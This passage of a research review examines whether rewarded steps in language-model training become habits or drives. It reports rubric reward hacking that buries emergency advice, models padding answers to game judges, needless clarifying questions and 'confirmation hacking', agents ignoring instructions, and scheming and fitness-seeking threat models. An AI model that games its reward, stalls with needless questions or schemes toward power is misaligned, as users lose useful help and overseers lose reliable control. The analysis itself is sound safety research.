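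The reply explains much of the behaviour, but a model following this rule would check less when it is likely to be right. On easier problems, the models in Long and colleagues' study instead devoted a larger share of their steps to reflection. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, a survey by Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), also describes evidence that models' internal activations contain information about whether an answer is correct, but that models use this information poorly when deciding whether to continue. If training doesn't penalize extra tokens and the extra checks are mostly harmless, it puts little pressure on the model to use this information better.

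### A habit so far

Checking grew in Wei and colleagues' training run without any reward for checks, so step rewards are not needed to produce that growth. They can make reasoning longer, as the audio study shows. The spread to easy problems and the effects of imitation both suggest a habit.

A model that loses a correct answer by continuing to think may be doing so because it doubts the answer and is trying to succeed. This harmful overthinking need not reflect a step-level drive, which would involve giving up success for the sake of the step. Outcome rewards also penalise wrong final answers, so they discourage this kind of checking whenever other rollouts on the same problem succeed.

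The closest thing to evidence of a drive comes from studies that Hu and colleagues summarise. Some models kept reasoning when told to answer directly, or set aside correct answers they had been given and started thinking again. Hu and colleagues call this a compulsion. Disobeying an instruction in order to take a step is one sign of a drive, but a model that reasoned before nearly every answer in training may do so out of habit. Checking a supplied answer is also reasonable, since it could be wrong.

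None of these studies tested whether a model in a setting unlike its training keeps checking after being told that further checks will lower its score.

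## What do models learn when the reward is a checklist with partial credit?

For tasks without a checkable answer, such as giving medical advice, developers increasingly give each prompt its own list of criteria, called a rubric. A judge model marks each criterion as met or unmet, and the reward is the share of the rubric the response satisfies. Each criterion is therefore a step reward for including one particular thing.

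Each item on a rubric is rewarded only once, so the total reward is capped, unlike with a flat bonus per tool call. Models trained on rubrics still learn to write very long answers, and in medicine their answers can become less suitable than they were before the training.

### How a rubric becomes a reward

Constitutional AI, an influential method from 2022, used the same fixed principles to judge every response (Shan and Shao, 2026, *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*). Later methods use criteria written separately for each prompt.

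Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had OpenAI models write 7 to 20 criteria for each of about 40,000 medical and science questions, using a reference answer as a guide. An "essential" criterion has a weight of 1.0, an "important" one 0.7 and an "optional" one 0.3. Avoiding a common mistake is worth 0.9. The reward is then:

reward = total weight of the criteria met ÷ total weight of all criteria

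They trained a seven-billion-parameter model with GRPO and compared it with one trained on a judge's overall rating from 1 to 10. Rubrics improved the score by up to 31% on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations that uses doctors' criteria, and by up to 7% on GPQA. Both figures are relative improvements, and both come from a version in which the judge reads the whole rubric and gives the response a single score, without the formula.

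*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) applies the idea to ordinary instructions. The researchers generated checklists for 130,000 of them, used the weighted scores to pick the better of two responses, and trained a model to prefer it. The model improved on all five tests, and its win rate on Arena-Hard, a test of general assistance, rose by three points. In early experiments, however, models sometimes wrote an overview of the answer instead of the answer, so the researchers added a requirement to every checklist that the response address the request directly, without unnecessary information.

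Automatically written rubrics can require things that a good answer doesn't need. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) includes one for a question about the age at which children typically get nursemaid's elbow, a common injury. A sufficient answer is "between one and four, most often at two or three". The rubric's 16 criteria include brevity, but also a section titled "Upper Age Limit", a numbered list of at least three anatomical factors, the exact phrase "ligament laxity" and two uses of each of the injury's technical names.

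### Three cheap criteria against a critical one

Suppose a user's father is sweating and has chest pain spreading to his left arm. The rubric has one essential criterion, telling the user to call an ambulance, which has a weight of 1.0. It also has three important criteria, weighted 0.7 each: explaining why the symptoms are dangerous, listing other possible causes, and mentioning risk factors such as smoking. The total weight is 3.1.

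A response that only says to call an ambulance scores 1.0 ÷ 3.1, or 0.32. A response that covers everything except the ambulance scores 2.1 ÷ 3.1, or 0.68. Training would favour the second response, even though it leaves out the only urgent advice.

GRPO can also remove the critical criterion from the comparison between rollouts. If every rollout recommends the ambulance, or none does, their rewards differ only on the less important criteria. Similarly, when every answer is right, a small tool bonus can be the only difference in reward.

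*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested whether real medical rubrics create such incentives before training any model on them. The researchers edited an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the reward changed on a 100-point scale. Naming a relevant item without analysing it added 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered the reward by 0.9 points, no more than the 1.1-point change from paraphrasing. Recommending a needless high-risk test made almost no difference to the reward.

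During training, the model is usually given only the user's prompt, so it can't work through the rubric item by item. It can learn what rubrics tend to include, and when extra material rarely loses points, adding anything that might be on the list will probably raise its score.

### Judge errors and gaps in the rubric

A rising rubric score can mean that the answers are better, that the judge is making mistakes, or that the rubric leaves out something important. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated these possibilities. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three frontier models then graded the same responses against the same rubrics.

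At regular intervals, the researchers measured the share, by weight, of the training judge's newly credited criteria that all three panel models rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and did not rise. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited the weak judge to a similar extent.

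Some of the improvement was real. On HealthBench, which was not used in training, the medical model's score rose from 21.4% to 31.6% with the strong judge. With the weak judge, it peaked at 29.3% and then fell to 27.7%.

The judges mostly erred by giving credit when a response met only part of a requirement, only implied the required content, or made a related but different point. The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the other, but the mix of errors was nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training. This suggests that the models were mostly producing more of the material that judges in general tend to over-credit, rather than finding blind spots peculiar to one judge.

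Mahmoud and colleagues then looked for problems that remain when the judge is strong. They had the panel compare the medical model trained with the strong judge against its starting model. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when it didn't. The table shows the panel's ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7.

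| Model | Completeness | Factual correctness | Conciseness | Relevance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.56 | 4.85 | 5.71 | 5.91 | 4.91 |
| After training | 5.63 | 4.00 | 2.80 | 4.82 | 3.89 |

The instructions for these ratings put long answers at a disadvantage by listing conciseness as a quality and defining factual correctness partly by the number of errors. A longer answer would score lower even if the same proportion of its claims were wrong. Still, a patient who reads more false statements is worse off, even if the proportion is the same.

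Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the problem to what rubrics reward. In their rubrics, 90.2% of the weight was for including something and 8.6% was for being correct or leaving something out. The model went from supplying 25.6% of the safety disclaimers that rubrics asked for to supplying 60.4%, the largest gain of any category. Average response length rose from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. They did not vary the balance of the rubrics, so these results are consistent with their explanation but don't prove it.

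Listing what an answer should contain is easier than listing every way it could go wrong. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an answer that names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The answer gets full marks because the rubric checks only the capital. The paper's method searches for such answers before training and revises the rubric to catch them. *MetaRubric* (2026) instead describes revising the criteria during training in response to the model's errors.

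### Scoring on a random half of the list

Yang, Guo and colleagues, who gave the nursemaid's elbow example, tracked when improvement turns into decline during training. They trained an eight-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics and tested it every 20 training steps on new questions with doctors' criteria. GPT-4o-mini, which also supplied the training reward, and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 both graded the answers.

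Both judges' scores rose until around step 240, when the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% and began to fall. The training judge's score kept rising to 72%. In a separate run on science questions, the stronger judge's score fell from 67.5% to about 46%. Late in training, many answers consisted mostly of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science answer reached the length limit.

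By this stage, the medical model was earning, on average, 98% of the available reward on its training prompts. Rollouts for the same prompt probably differed by only one or two minor criteria, and GRPO would amplify those small differences. That could help explain the late decline, although this wasn't tested in the study.

The proposed remedy is to leave out a random part of each rubric at every training step. All rollouts for a prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their rewards stay comparable. A template that satisfies one generic criterion is then rewarded only when that criterion is included.

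When about half the criteria were randomly left out, the stronger judge gave average scores late in training of 30.1% instead of 28.2% in medicine and 57.4% instead of 50.4% in science. The peak scores hardly changed, and the science model still fell 16.4 points from its peak. This makes sense because every criterion still counts over many steps, so random omission makes the incentive noisier but doesn't remove it.

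The medical result is weak evidence because most settings had only one run. When Yang and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter model twice with half the medical criteria left out, it averaged 26.2% in one run and 23.1% in the other. With all the criteria included, it averaged 23.2%. The gain in science is larger than the difference between those two runs.

### The call to 911

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* shows the clearest harm and also tests changes to the scoring. The researchers trained a four-billion-parameter model on the weighted sum of medical criteria and measured its coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the model's score on HealthBench's detailed, prompt-specific criteria. Appropriateness is its score on a separate set of doctors' criteria for whether the answer makes the right decision for the user. They used neither set in training.

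Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In one emergency, the model wrote 2,165 characters before it first advised calling 911. In response to "My baby has a fever", it wrote 10,890 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria, one of which was to avoid burying the referral in a verbose answer.

To solve this, the researchers sort the criteria into two to five groups and give credit for a group only if the response meets every criterion in it. For a user with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, they sorted 32 criteria into four groups: recognising an emergency, possible causes, expected tests and clear communication. Each group also has a failure clause. For example, the emergency group fails if the response presents the situation as non-urgent.

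In the chest pain example, a developer could group the ambulance with the explanation of the danger, with a combined weight of 1.7, and put the other causes and risk factors in a second group worth 1.4. A response that covers only the first group scores 0.55 under either method. The response that omits the ambulance drops from 0.68 to 0.45, so it no longer scores higher than the first response.

The table shows how different scoring methods affected the medical model. All the trained models used reinforcement learning on the same prompts.

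| Scoring method | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Separate criteria, added up | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Same, with half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Groups, original wording | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Groups, rewritten with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| Same, with partial credit in each group | 36.3 | 35.1 | 11,500 |
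| One overall score for the whole checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |

Grouping the criteria raised the appropriateness score by 10.8 points over adding up separate criteria, but the score was still well below the untrained model's. The model could still earn more reward by covering more groups, and its answers remained more than three times as long as before training.

All-or-nothing credit does not seem to explain the gain, since partial credit within each group worked about as well. So did one overall score, the approach that had also worked best for Gunjal and colleagues. In all of these methods, the judge scores several criteria together, so satisfying a single easy item no longer earns a fixed number of points. Shortening the answers without changing the scoring made almost no difference.

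Another model was trained to imitate whichever of six candidate answers had the best rubric score. Its appropriateness rose to 66.3, perhaps partly because a stronger model had written the answers. Selecting finished answers by their score may also be safer than training on the score directly, as with process reward models.

How far the score falls depends on which model judges it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which produced the scores in the table, agreed with doctors almost as well as doctors agreed with one another. When the judge was a model from the same family as the training judge, the score fell only 8.2 points, from 78.0 to 69.8.

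The effect also varies by subject. On a broader measure of appropriateness, training on separate criteria lowered scores by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in general dialogue, but raised them by 16.0 in writing. The researchers don't have an explanation for the improvement in writing.

### One judge's preferences, a general style or a drive

The models partly adapted to the judge used in training. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, coverage rose by 17.7 points when graded by a model from the training judge's family, but by only 5.5 points when graded by DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A better judge doesn't remove the problem, since Mahmoud and colleagues' medical model became long-winded even when trained with the strong judge.

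The model's answers also got longer on HealthBench, from 2,067 to 3,444 characters, although it had never trained on those prompts or criteria. A general style of covering everything explains this better than adaptation to particular rubrics does.

Another of their experiments supports this. With the rubric in its prompt, the untrained medical model earned 0.75 from the panel, while the model trained with the weak judge never earned more than 0.38 without the rubric. The untrained model could already satisfy most criteria when given them, so training may largely have taught it to predict what they would be. In the terms used here, this is a step-level habit, in which the model adds disclaimers, lists and background whenever a question resembles those in training.

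When a model buries advice to call emergency services under background information, this is not evidence of a drive to tick checklist items, because the training reward favoured the behaviour. A model with such a drive would be expected to do the same, putting the items ahead of the user's interests.

The available tests without a rubric measure accuracy, not the urge to cover everything. On MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions, the model scored 65.2% before training, 62.6% after training on separate criteria, and 65.1% after training with grouped scoring. The small drop with separate criteria could have many causes, and the scores don't show whether the model padded its answers.

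Tests on unrelated tasks would reveal more. The three 2026 studies used new questions from the same broad fields as the training, so they can't show whether a model trained on medical rubrics also pads an email or a piece of code. They also didn't include prompts that asked for a one-sentence answer or warned that extra items would lose marks. A model that has only learned a style should mostly follow such instructions, with some slips.

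## Do rewards for writing tests and asking questions lead to too much of both?

Users want an assistant to ask questions when a request is unclear and a coding agent to test its work, but they want both in moderation. Developers can reward either step. Experiments on small models link such rewards to needless questions. Excessive testing is easy to find, but its link to a reward is only a suspicion.

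### How training rewards a question

If a grader scores only the model's next reply, a question scores badly because it contains no answer. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by using a simulated user, a second language model that plays a person with a hidden goal. The simulated user continues the conversation for a few turns after each candidate reply, and the reply's score depends on how the conversation turns out. The score combines success at the task, a penalty for length and a judge model's rating of how interactive the conversation was.

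In one example, the user wants a function that splits a text file into words. The original model wrote one immediately, but the function also removed common words, which made the result wrong. The trained model first asked which splitting tool to use and how to handle errors. Both replies score zero if the reward is for correct code in the next reply, but the question scores much higher when the reward is based on the simulated conversation.

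The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on coding conversations and then tested it on questions about short passages. The model asked for clarification on 52.8% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16.3% before training. But it also asked for clarification on 27.7% of the clear questions, where none was needed, up from 9.6%. The comparison doesn't show which part of the reward was responsible. The interactivity rating may have contributed, since asking questions is an easy way to seem interactive.

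A model can ask needless questions without being rewarded for asking. In a study with 201 people writing documents, Wu and colleagues also tested the original Llama model, instructing it to ask questions. One participant complained that it kept asking the same questions. People finished 15.6% sooner with the trained model, although some said that it too asked for information they had already given.

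Other designs try to reward only useful questions. *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively* (2025) describes a reward for questions that bring out information the model lacked. *IntentRL* (2026) adds penalties for questions that repeat earlier ones, go off topic or merely restate the request.

### Counting needed and needless questions

*When and How Should an Agent Clarify* separates the effects of two rewards for asking. One is the information reward described earlier, which measures how much the user's reply helps to predict the correct answer. The other is a bonus that depends on whether the request was really ambiguous:

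| | Model asks | Model does not ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous request | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear request | −0.3 | 0 |

The researchers trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on questions about financial tables, with and without each reward. They also rewarded every version for correct answers. The answer score, out of 100, measures how closely the model's answer matches the correct one.

| Rewards for asking | Asks when ambiguous (%) | Asks when clear (%) | Answer score |
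|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 8.7 | 3.5 | 68.3 |
| Information reward only | 17.1 | 3.6 | 73.6 |
| Ambiguity bonus only | 76.3 | 16.7 | 74.4 |
| Both | 87.3 | 26.0 | 79.5 |

The model with both rewards asked needless clarifying questions about seven times as often as the model with neither, even though each one was penalized. Only about 16% of the questions in this dataset are ambiguous, so for every 1,000 of them, the model with both rewards would ask for clarification about 140 times when it needed to and 218 times when it didn't, compared with 14 and 29 for the model with neither.

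The bonus tolerates some needless asking by design. Suppose the model can't tell whether a request is ambiguous and the probability that it is ambiguous is q. Asking earns 0.3q − 0.3(1 − q) on average, and not asking earns −0.3q. Asking therefore earns more whenever q is above one third. If the developer also gave 0.3 for correctly staying silent on a clear request, the threshold would rise to one half. (GRPO rescales the rewards within each group, so the actual thresholds will differ.)

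This is good evidence that rewards for asking can cause needless questions, because the four versions differ in little else. However, there was only one run per version, and the size of the effect varies. With a bonus of 0.5 instead of 0.3, the model asked for clarification on 18.8% of clear questions instead of 26.0%. With the full reward, models built on Gemma and Zephyr asked on only 3.1% and 4.4% of clear questions, but still asked on most ambiguous ones.

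The choice of comparison also matters. The original Qwen model, when simply given the option of asking, asked on 41.0% of clear questions and 32.9% of ambiguous ones. The fully rewarded model asked fewer needless questions than the original and far more useful ones.

In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) rewarded questions more generously. They removed or obscured three to five pieces of information in each of 300 coding and database tasks. An agent can discover these gaps as it works and ask a simulated colleague about them. In training, the agent earned 0.3 for a question about a gap and lost 0.1 for an irrelevant or repeated one. At the end, it also earned a reward equal to the share of the gaps it had found.

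In a task with four gaps, finding a new one adds 0.3 to the reward immediately and 0.25 at the end. A question increases the expected reward if it has more than about a 15% chance of finding a gap, so the model has plenty of room to guess. But when Trinh and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, a larger share of its questions became relevant, and it found more of the gaps. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on coding tasks, and training on coding tasks improved its questions on database tasks.

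In this case, the incentive to ask too much did not make the questions worse. But every task was missing information, so the experiment can't show how often the trained model would ask questions when a request was complete.

Leading commercial models often ask too few useful questions and too many useless ones. On the database tasks, GPT-5.4 asked about only 22.7% of the gaps, and just over half of its questions were relevant. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro found 59.2% of the gaps, but only 35.6% of its questions were relevant. In *CONTRA* (2026), a study of coding requests, the newer GPT-5.5 asked only 15.1% of the key questions when prompted directly.

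*PersonaCUABench* (2026) covers agents that operate a computer for a user, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Of the 609 questions the agents asked, 24% concerned something the user had left out, 53% concerned something the user had already stated, and the rest were unrelated to any requirement. On tasks that involved an action, the agents asked questions in 78% of cases where the user wanted to review first, but in 16% of cases where the user told them to act. They could evidently adjust to the user's wishes, which agents with a strong drive to ask would not do.

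### Needless confirmation in ChatGPT

OpenAI tracks "confirmation hacking", in which a model seeks needless confirmation or clarification instead of completing the task. Williams and colleagues found it in 45.0 of every 100,000 ChatGPT replies from GPT-5.2 and 17.6 of every 100,000 from GPT-5.4. Using simulated conversations, they had forecast a rate of 22.6 for GPT-5.4, so they correctly predicted a large fall.

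Williams and colleagues don't identify a reward that the model is exploiting, although the name suggests there is one. A reward for clarifying questions could have caused the behaviour. So could a grader that scored a cautious question higher than a wrong answer, because the model could then ask a question to avoid risking failure on a hard task. There is no direct evidence for either explanation.

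OpenAI trains its models to ask users before taking some actions. According to OpenAI, earlier models that operated computers learned a single policy on when to ask. The company trained GPT-5.4 to follow policies in its instructions instead, so that developers could adjust them. Training a model to ask before a risky purchase might make it ask before harmless tasks too, but OpenAI hasn't reported a test of this.

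The cause of the fall is also unknown. GPT-5.4 may have become better at recognising when a question is needless, or it may just ask less in general. On HealthBench, the test of medical conversations, it sought much less context than GPT-5.2. OpenAI found that it was more precise when it had enough information but worse at asking when information might be missing. This is only weak evidence for the second explanation, because medical tests differ from ordinary ChatGPT conversations.

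The rates also exclude Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Unnecessary requests for confirmation may be more disruptive in Codex, since an agent that stops to ask can leave a long task unfinished until the user returns.

### How training can reward a test

If a developer rewards a coding agent for each test it writes, the agent could collect reward for copies of the same test. A better measure is coverage, the share of the program's lines that the tests run. If one test runs eight lines of a ten-line program and another runs the remaining two, coverage is 100%, and further tests neither increase nor reduce the reward.

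Coverage has a different weakness, because a test can run a line without checking whether its result is right. A stricter reward would depend on whether the tests can tell correct code from incorrect code. The developer breaks the program in, say, five ways and counts how many broken versions the tests catch. The tests must also pass on the correct program, because otherwise a test that always failed would get full marks.

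*SWE Atlas* (2026) uses broken code in this way to grade coding agents, along with a list of the tests each task requires. Better models wrote fewer, more precise tests. The grading is for evaluation, not training, but it shows that a measure of test quality doesn't have to favour writing more tests.

Developers can also train a coder and a tester together, as in Stronger-MAS. If both agents earned reward whenever the code passed the tests, the tester could secure reward for both by writing very easy tests. Stronger-MAS reduces this risk by checking the tests against known inputs and outputs.

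### How often agents write tests, and whether the tests help

Rewarding only the outcome can encourage a model to write tests, as it can encourage tool calls, because a test may catch a mistake and an unnecessary test usually does no harm.

*Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) examined how six models from late 2025 tried to fix 500 real software issues. The standard instructions did not ask for new test files, but they did suggest testing unusual cases, so the models had some prompting to test.

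| Model | Issues solved (%) | Attempts with new test files (%) | Files per attempt that had any |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.4 | 83.6 | 3.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2 | 62.0 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 71.8 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 63.4 | 97.6 | 3.6 |
| MiniMax M2 | 61.0 | 98.6 | 5.2 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | 60.0 | 88.4 | 3.7 |

GPT-5.2 solved nearly as many issues as the best model while almost never writing a test file. It could still have run the project's existing tests or quick checks on the command line, since the count includes only test files it wrote.

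The five models that often wrote test files used more statements that printed a value than statements that checked one, so many of the files were not really tests. When Claude Opus 4.5 solved an issue and wrote test files in the process, it averaged about 20 print statements and five checks per attempt. Printing values can help an agent understand a program, so the files may have been useful even when they verified little. A coverage reward would give them full credit for every line they ran, whether or not they checked the results.

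Chen and colleagues then changed the instructions, asking two models to write at least one new test file and telling two others not to write any.

| Model | Instruction | Attempts with new test files (%) | Issues solved | Change in input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 2.4 → 95.6 | 359 → 359 | +9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 62.0 → 97.8 | 371 → 366 | −3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write no tests | 97.6 → 30.2 | 317 → 304 | −49.0% |
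| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write no tests | 88.4 → 14.6 | 300 → 291 | −32.9% |

None of the changes in issues solved was statistically significant. For Kimi K2 Thinking, the plausible effect of going without the tests ranges from a loss of 6.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.2, so the tests may have helped a little, but the model read about twice as much text with them. Each model attempted each issue only once under each of the two sets of instructions, and some software versions differed between them.

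Kimi K2 Thinking still wrote test files in 151 of its 500 attempts after being told not to. A drive or a strong habit could explain this equally well. The model complied most of the time, and the study didn't measure whether it ignores unrelated instructions about as often.

The study compares finished models whose developers used different data and different, mostly undisclosed rewards, so it can't show whether a reward for writing tests made any of them write too many. Showing that would require training the same model with and without the reward, as *When and How Should an Agent Clarify* did for questions.

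### Why the same bonus has different effects

Writing a test adds work to an attempt, but asking a question hands work back to the user and may end the attempt. Suppose a coding agent earns 1 point for a correct program and succeeds 80% of the time. If the developer adds 0.1 points for writing a test, a harmless test raises the expected reward from 0.8 to 0.9, so the agent should write one every time. If the developer instead adds 0.1 points for asking a question, and the question ends the attempt, asking lowers the expected reward from 0.8 to 0.1. The agent should then ask only when its chance of success is below 10%, which would make its questions a way of giving up on hard tasks.

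A simulated user replies to questions and lets the attempt continue, so a harmless question now raises the expected reward to 0.9, just as a test does. Simulated users make it possible to teach useful questions, but they also remove the main deterrent to needless ones, so the developer has to penalise those separately.

Without either bonus, a question that ends the attempt earns no reward, while an unnecessary test leaves the expected reward at 0.8. Training on outcomes alone should therefore produce agents that ask too little and often test too much. Most of the models in these studies fit this pattern, but GPT-5.2 wrote almost no test files, so excessive testing is not inevitable.

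## Why might a rewarded step become an end in itself, and why might it not?

Habits, exploited rewards and the lack of any penalty can explain nearly all the excess steps described so far. The case for expecting a step-level drive as well rests mainly on an argument about what training can tell apart:

1. Training strengthens whatever disposition produces rewarded behaviour.
2. Wanting a step for its own sake can produce that behaviour as well as wanting the outcome does.
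3. Training tasks rarely separate the two.
4. A model may therefore end up wanting the step for its own sake.

"Wanting" here refers only to choices, as in the definition of a step-level drive. The argument shows only that this may happen. The possibility still deserves attention because an agent that treats a means as an end can produce very bad outcomes, as *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows with a formal example.

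### Keys and chests

In the classic demonstration, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021) trained a small neural network to play a simple video game set in mazes containing keys and chests. Opening a chest uses up one key. The network earned reward for each chest it opened and nothing for picking up keys.

The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful and the number of keys limited how much reward the agent could earn. The researchers then tested the agent in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, where half the keys were useless. It still went out of its way to collect all of them before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the attempt trying to collect the keys it was already carrying, which were displayed in the corner of the screen, instead of opening the remaining chests.

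An agent can come to pursue a step even when training rewards only the outcome. Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent only for opening chests, but it learned to pursue the keys that open them. They suggest that keys were easier to learn to pursue because the agent came across them more often than it managed to open chests. They think a stand-in for the real goal is more likely to replace it if the stand-in is simpler or provides more frequent feedback. Step rewards are meant to provide such frequent feedback.

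The agent's behaviour is closer to a step-level drive than to a habit, since it gave up reward to collect keys. But a simple rule, such as "go to the nearest key, or to a chest if there are no keys", would produce most of this behaviour. The network chose each move from the current picture alone. It's debatable whether such a rule counts as a goal.

To tell whether an agent is pursuing a goal or following fixed reactions to whatever is in front of it, Langosco and colleagues propose comparing how well each explanation predicts its path. In a simple grid, their method classed paths that led efficiently to the wrong place as goal-directed with a probability above 0.999. However, the researchers generated those paths themselves, and they didn't apply the method to the keys and chests task.

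Evidence from a maze agent may be relevant to language models, since *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that useless keys also influenced a language-model agent.

### What reward strengthens

Reinforcement learning makes the tokens in better rollouts more likely in similar contexts, which strengthens whatever processing produced them. That processing need not involve any thought of reward, so the update does not necessarily give the model the goal of getting it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, accept that a model can earn high reward consistently without having a concept of reward. Evolution, which Langosco and colleagues also use as a comparison, selected humans for leaving descendants, yet people tend to care more about things like food and love.

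Selecting for reward also selects for everything that reliably goes with it. If every correct answer in training came after a search, the training favoured searching as much as being correct. The reward alone doesn't determine which of these the model will pursue in other situations, or whether it will pursue anything. The training may only have produced many separate patterns of behaviour, such as searching when a question mentions an obscure person.

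This is a good reason not to assume that a rewarded behaviour becomes a goal, and the separate patterns it describes are step-level habits in the sense used here. But it is a stronger objection to the idea that models pursue reward than to the idea that they pursue steps. If agents come to value things that accompanied reward, a step that the developer rewards directly is an obvious candidate.

Another experiment by Langosco and colleagues suggests that two parts of the same agent can learn different substitutes for the goal. In CoinRun, an agent runs through a level to reach a coin, which was always at the right-hand end during training. One part of the agent chose its moves, and another estimated how much reward to expect. The estimates were highest at the end wall, whether or not a coin was there. But when the researchers let the agent pass through the wall, the part that chose moves kept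 sending it right in all 114 cases.

### Three kinds of motive

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from an AI safety organisation, uses a framework called the behavioral selection model. It asks which motives are likely to survive training, where a motive is any pattern in the model's processing that helps choose its actions. The framework draws a causal graph of what those actions lead to. For a search agent, a simplified version is:

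search → useful information → correct answer → reward → the motive grows stronger → it influences the released model → long-term consequences

A motive is more likely to survive if the actions it causes strengthen it. The framework sorts motives by the part of the graph they aim at.

Fitness-seekers aim at influence on the released model, or at an outcome shortly before it, such as reward. Schemers aim at a later outcome, such as long-term power, and perform well in training to keep their influence. Kludges are sets of motives aimed at earlier outcomes, which together happen to produce rewarded behaviour.

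A drive toward an intermediate step belongs among the kludges because it aims at a point near the start of the graph. It could only be one of several drives in the model. A model that wanted only to search would never give an answer, so it would lose the outcome reward. A drive toward the step can do as well in training as a drive toward the outcome only if something else makes the model stop and finish the task.

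All three kinds of motive could lead to nearly the same behaviour in training, so other factors determine which one develops. Redwood Research argues that a single goal may have an advantage if it applies in every context. Suppose a tenth of a model's training tasks involve search. Training then has many more chances to strengthen a motive to find out what earns reward and do it than a motive to search, because the first can help on every task and not only on that tenth.

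The same reasoning suggests that a step is more likely to become an end in itself if it is useful in many situations. Checking one's work can help in mathematics, coding and law, so a drive toward checking would have more chances to develop than a drive toward using a browser as a calculator, which is rarely useful.

Schemers also have a single goal that applies everywhere. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) adds that a very wide variety of goals could give a model a reason to scheme. He estimates a 25% chance that training a capable, goal-directed model with standard methods would produce one that performs well partly to gain power later. But a schemer has to work out that performing well serves its long-term goal, and this extra reasoning may hurt its performance. Redwood Research suggests that the reasoning could also fade if it always leads to the same conclusion during training. The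 model would then keep trying to be selected after losing its original reason, which would make it a fitness-seeker.

Kludges don't require this reasoning or even a concept of reward, since training can strengthen each part directly in the contexts where it helps. But they need many parts to cover many contexts, and the parts may not work together in a new context. Redwood Research suspects that models with kludged motives are less dangerous because they are less ambitious and depend more on familiar circumstances.

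In the terms used here, a fitness-seeker that searches to earn a bonus is exploiting a step reward, while a kludge could contain habits, drives or both. These can be hard to distinguish from outside. Redwood Research describes fitness-seekers that always act as though they might be in training, however strong the evidence that they aren't. Such a model would keep searching in ordinary use, as would a model with a habit. Redwood Research also expects real motives to be mixed.

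### When each step has its own reward

Step rewards could encourage the model to treat a step separately from the task. In basic reinforcement learning, the algorithm strengthens an action according to its return, which is the sum of the rewards that follow it:

return = reward now + γ × next reward + γ² × the one after + …

If the only reward comes at the end and the discount factor γ is 1, every action in the rollout has the same return. Choosing an action to maximise its own return is then also best for the whole task.

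When several steps are rewarded, actions can have different returns without necessarily conflicting. If a search earns 0.3 and the correct answer later earns 1, the search has a return of 1.3, most of which depends on the answer. A conflict arises if the algorithm scores actions by different standards. For example, a developer might credit each search only for how useful it looked. A search that looked useful but misled the model would then receive full credit, while the final answer would receive the whole penalty.

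Redwood Research argues that such differences favour what it calls return-on-the-action seekers, models that choose each action for the score that action receives rather than for the reward for the whole attempt. Their motive would still follow the reward and should change when the scoring does, so it would not be a step-level drive. But separate credit for steps, which can make training more informative, can also weaken the connection between a step and its purpose in this way.

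### How often training must separate step from outcome

Training a model on tasks where a step conflicts with the intended outcome could prevent the step from replacing that outcome as the model's goal. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) prove in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* that a substitute goal can survive training if such tasks are too rare.

Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1, and always searching ruins the answer on 2% of training tasks but does no harm on the others. A model that always searches then has an average reward at most 0.02 below the best possible. Training rarely finds the best model, and if it can stop at any model within 0.03 of the best, it can stop at this one. The theorem shows only that this can happen, not which of the nearly optimal models training tends to find.

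The researchers also used three small games to test how common the conflicts need to be. In their version of keys and chests, ordinary levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, and levels that separated the two goals had 10 keys and 3 chests.

| Game | Intended goal | Substitute goal | Share of separating levels needed |
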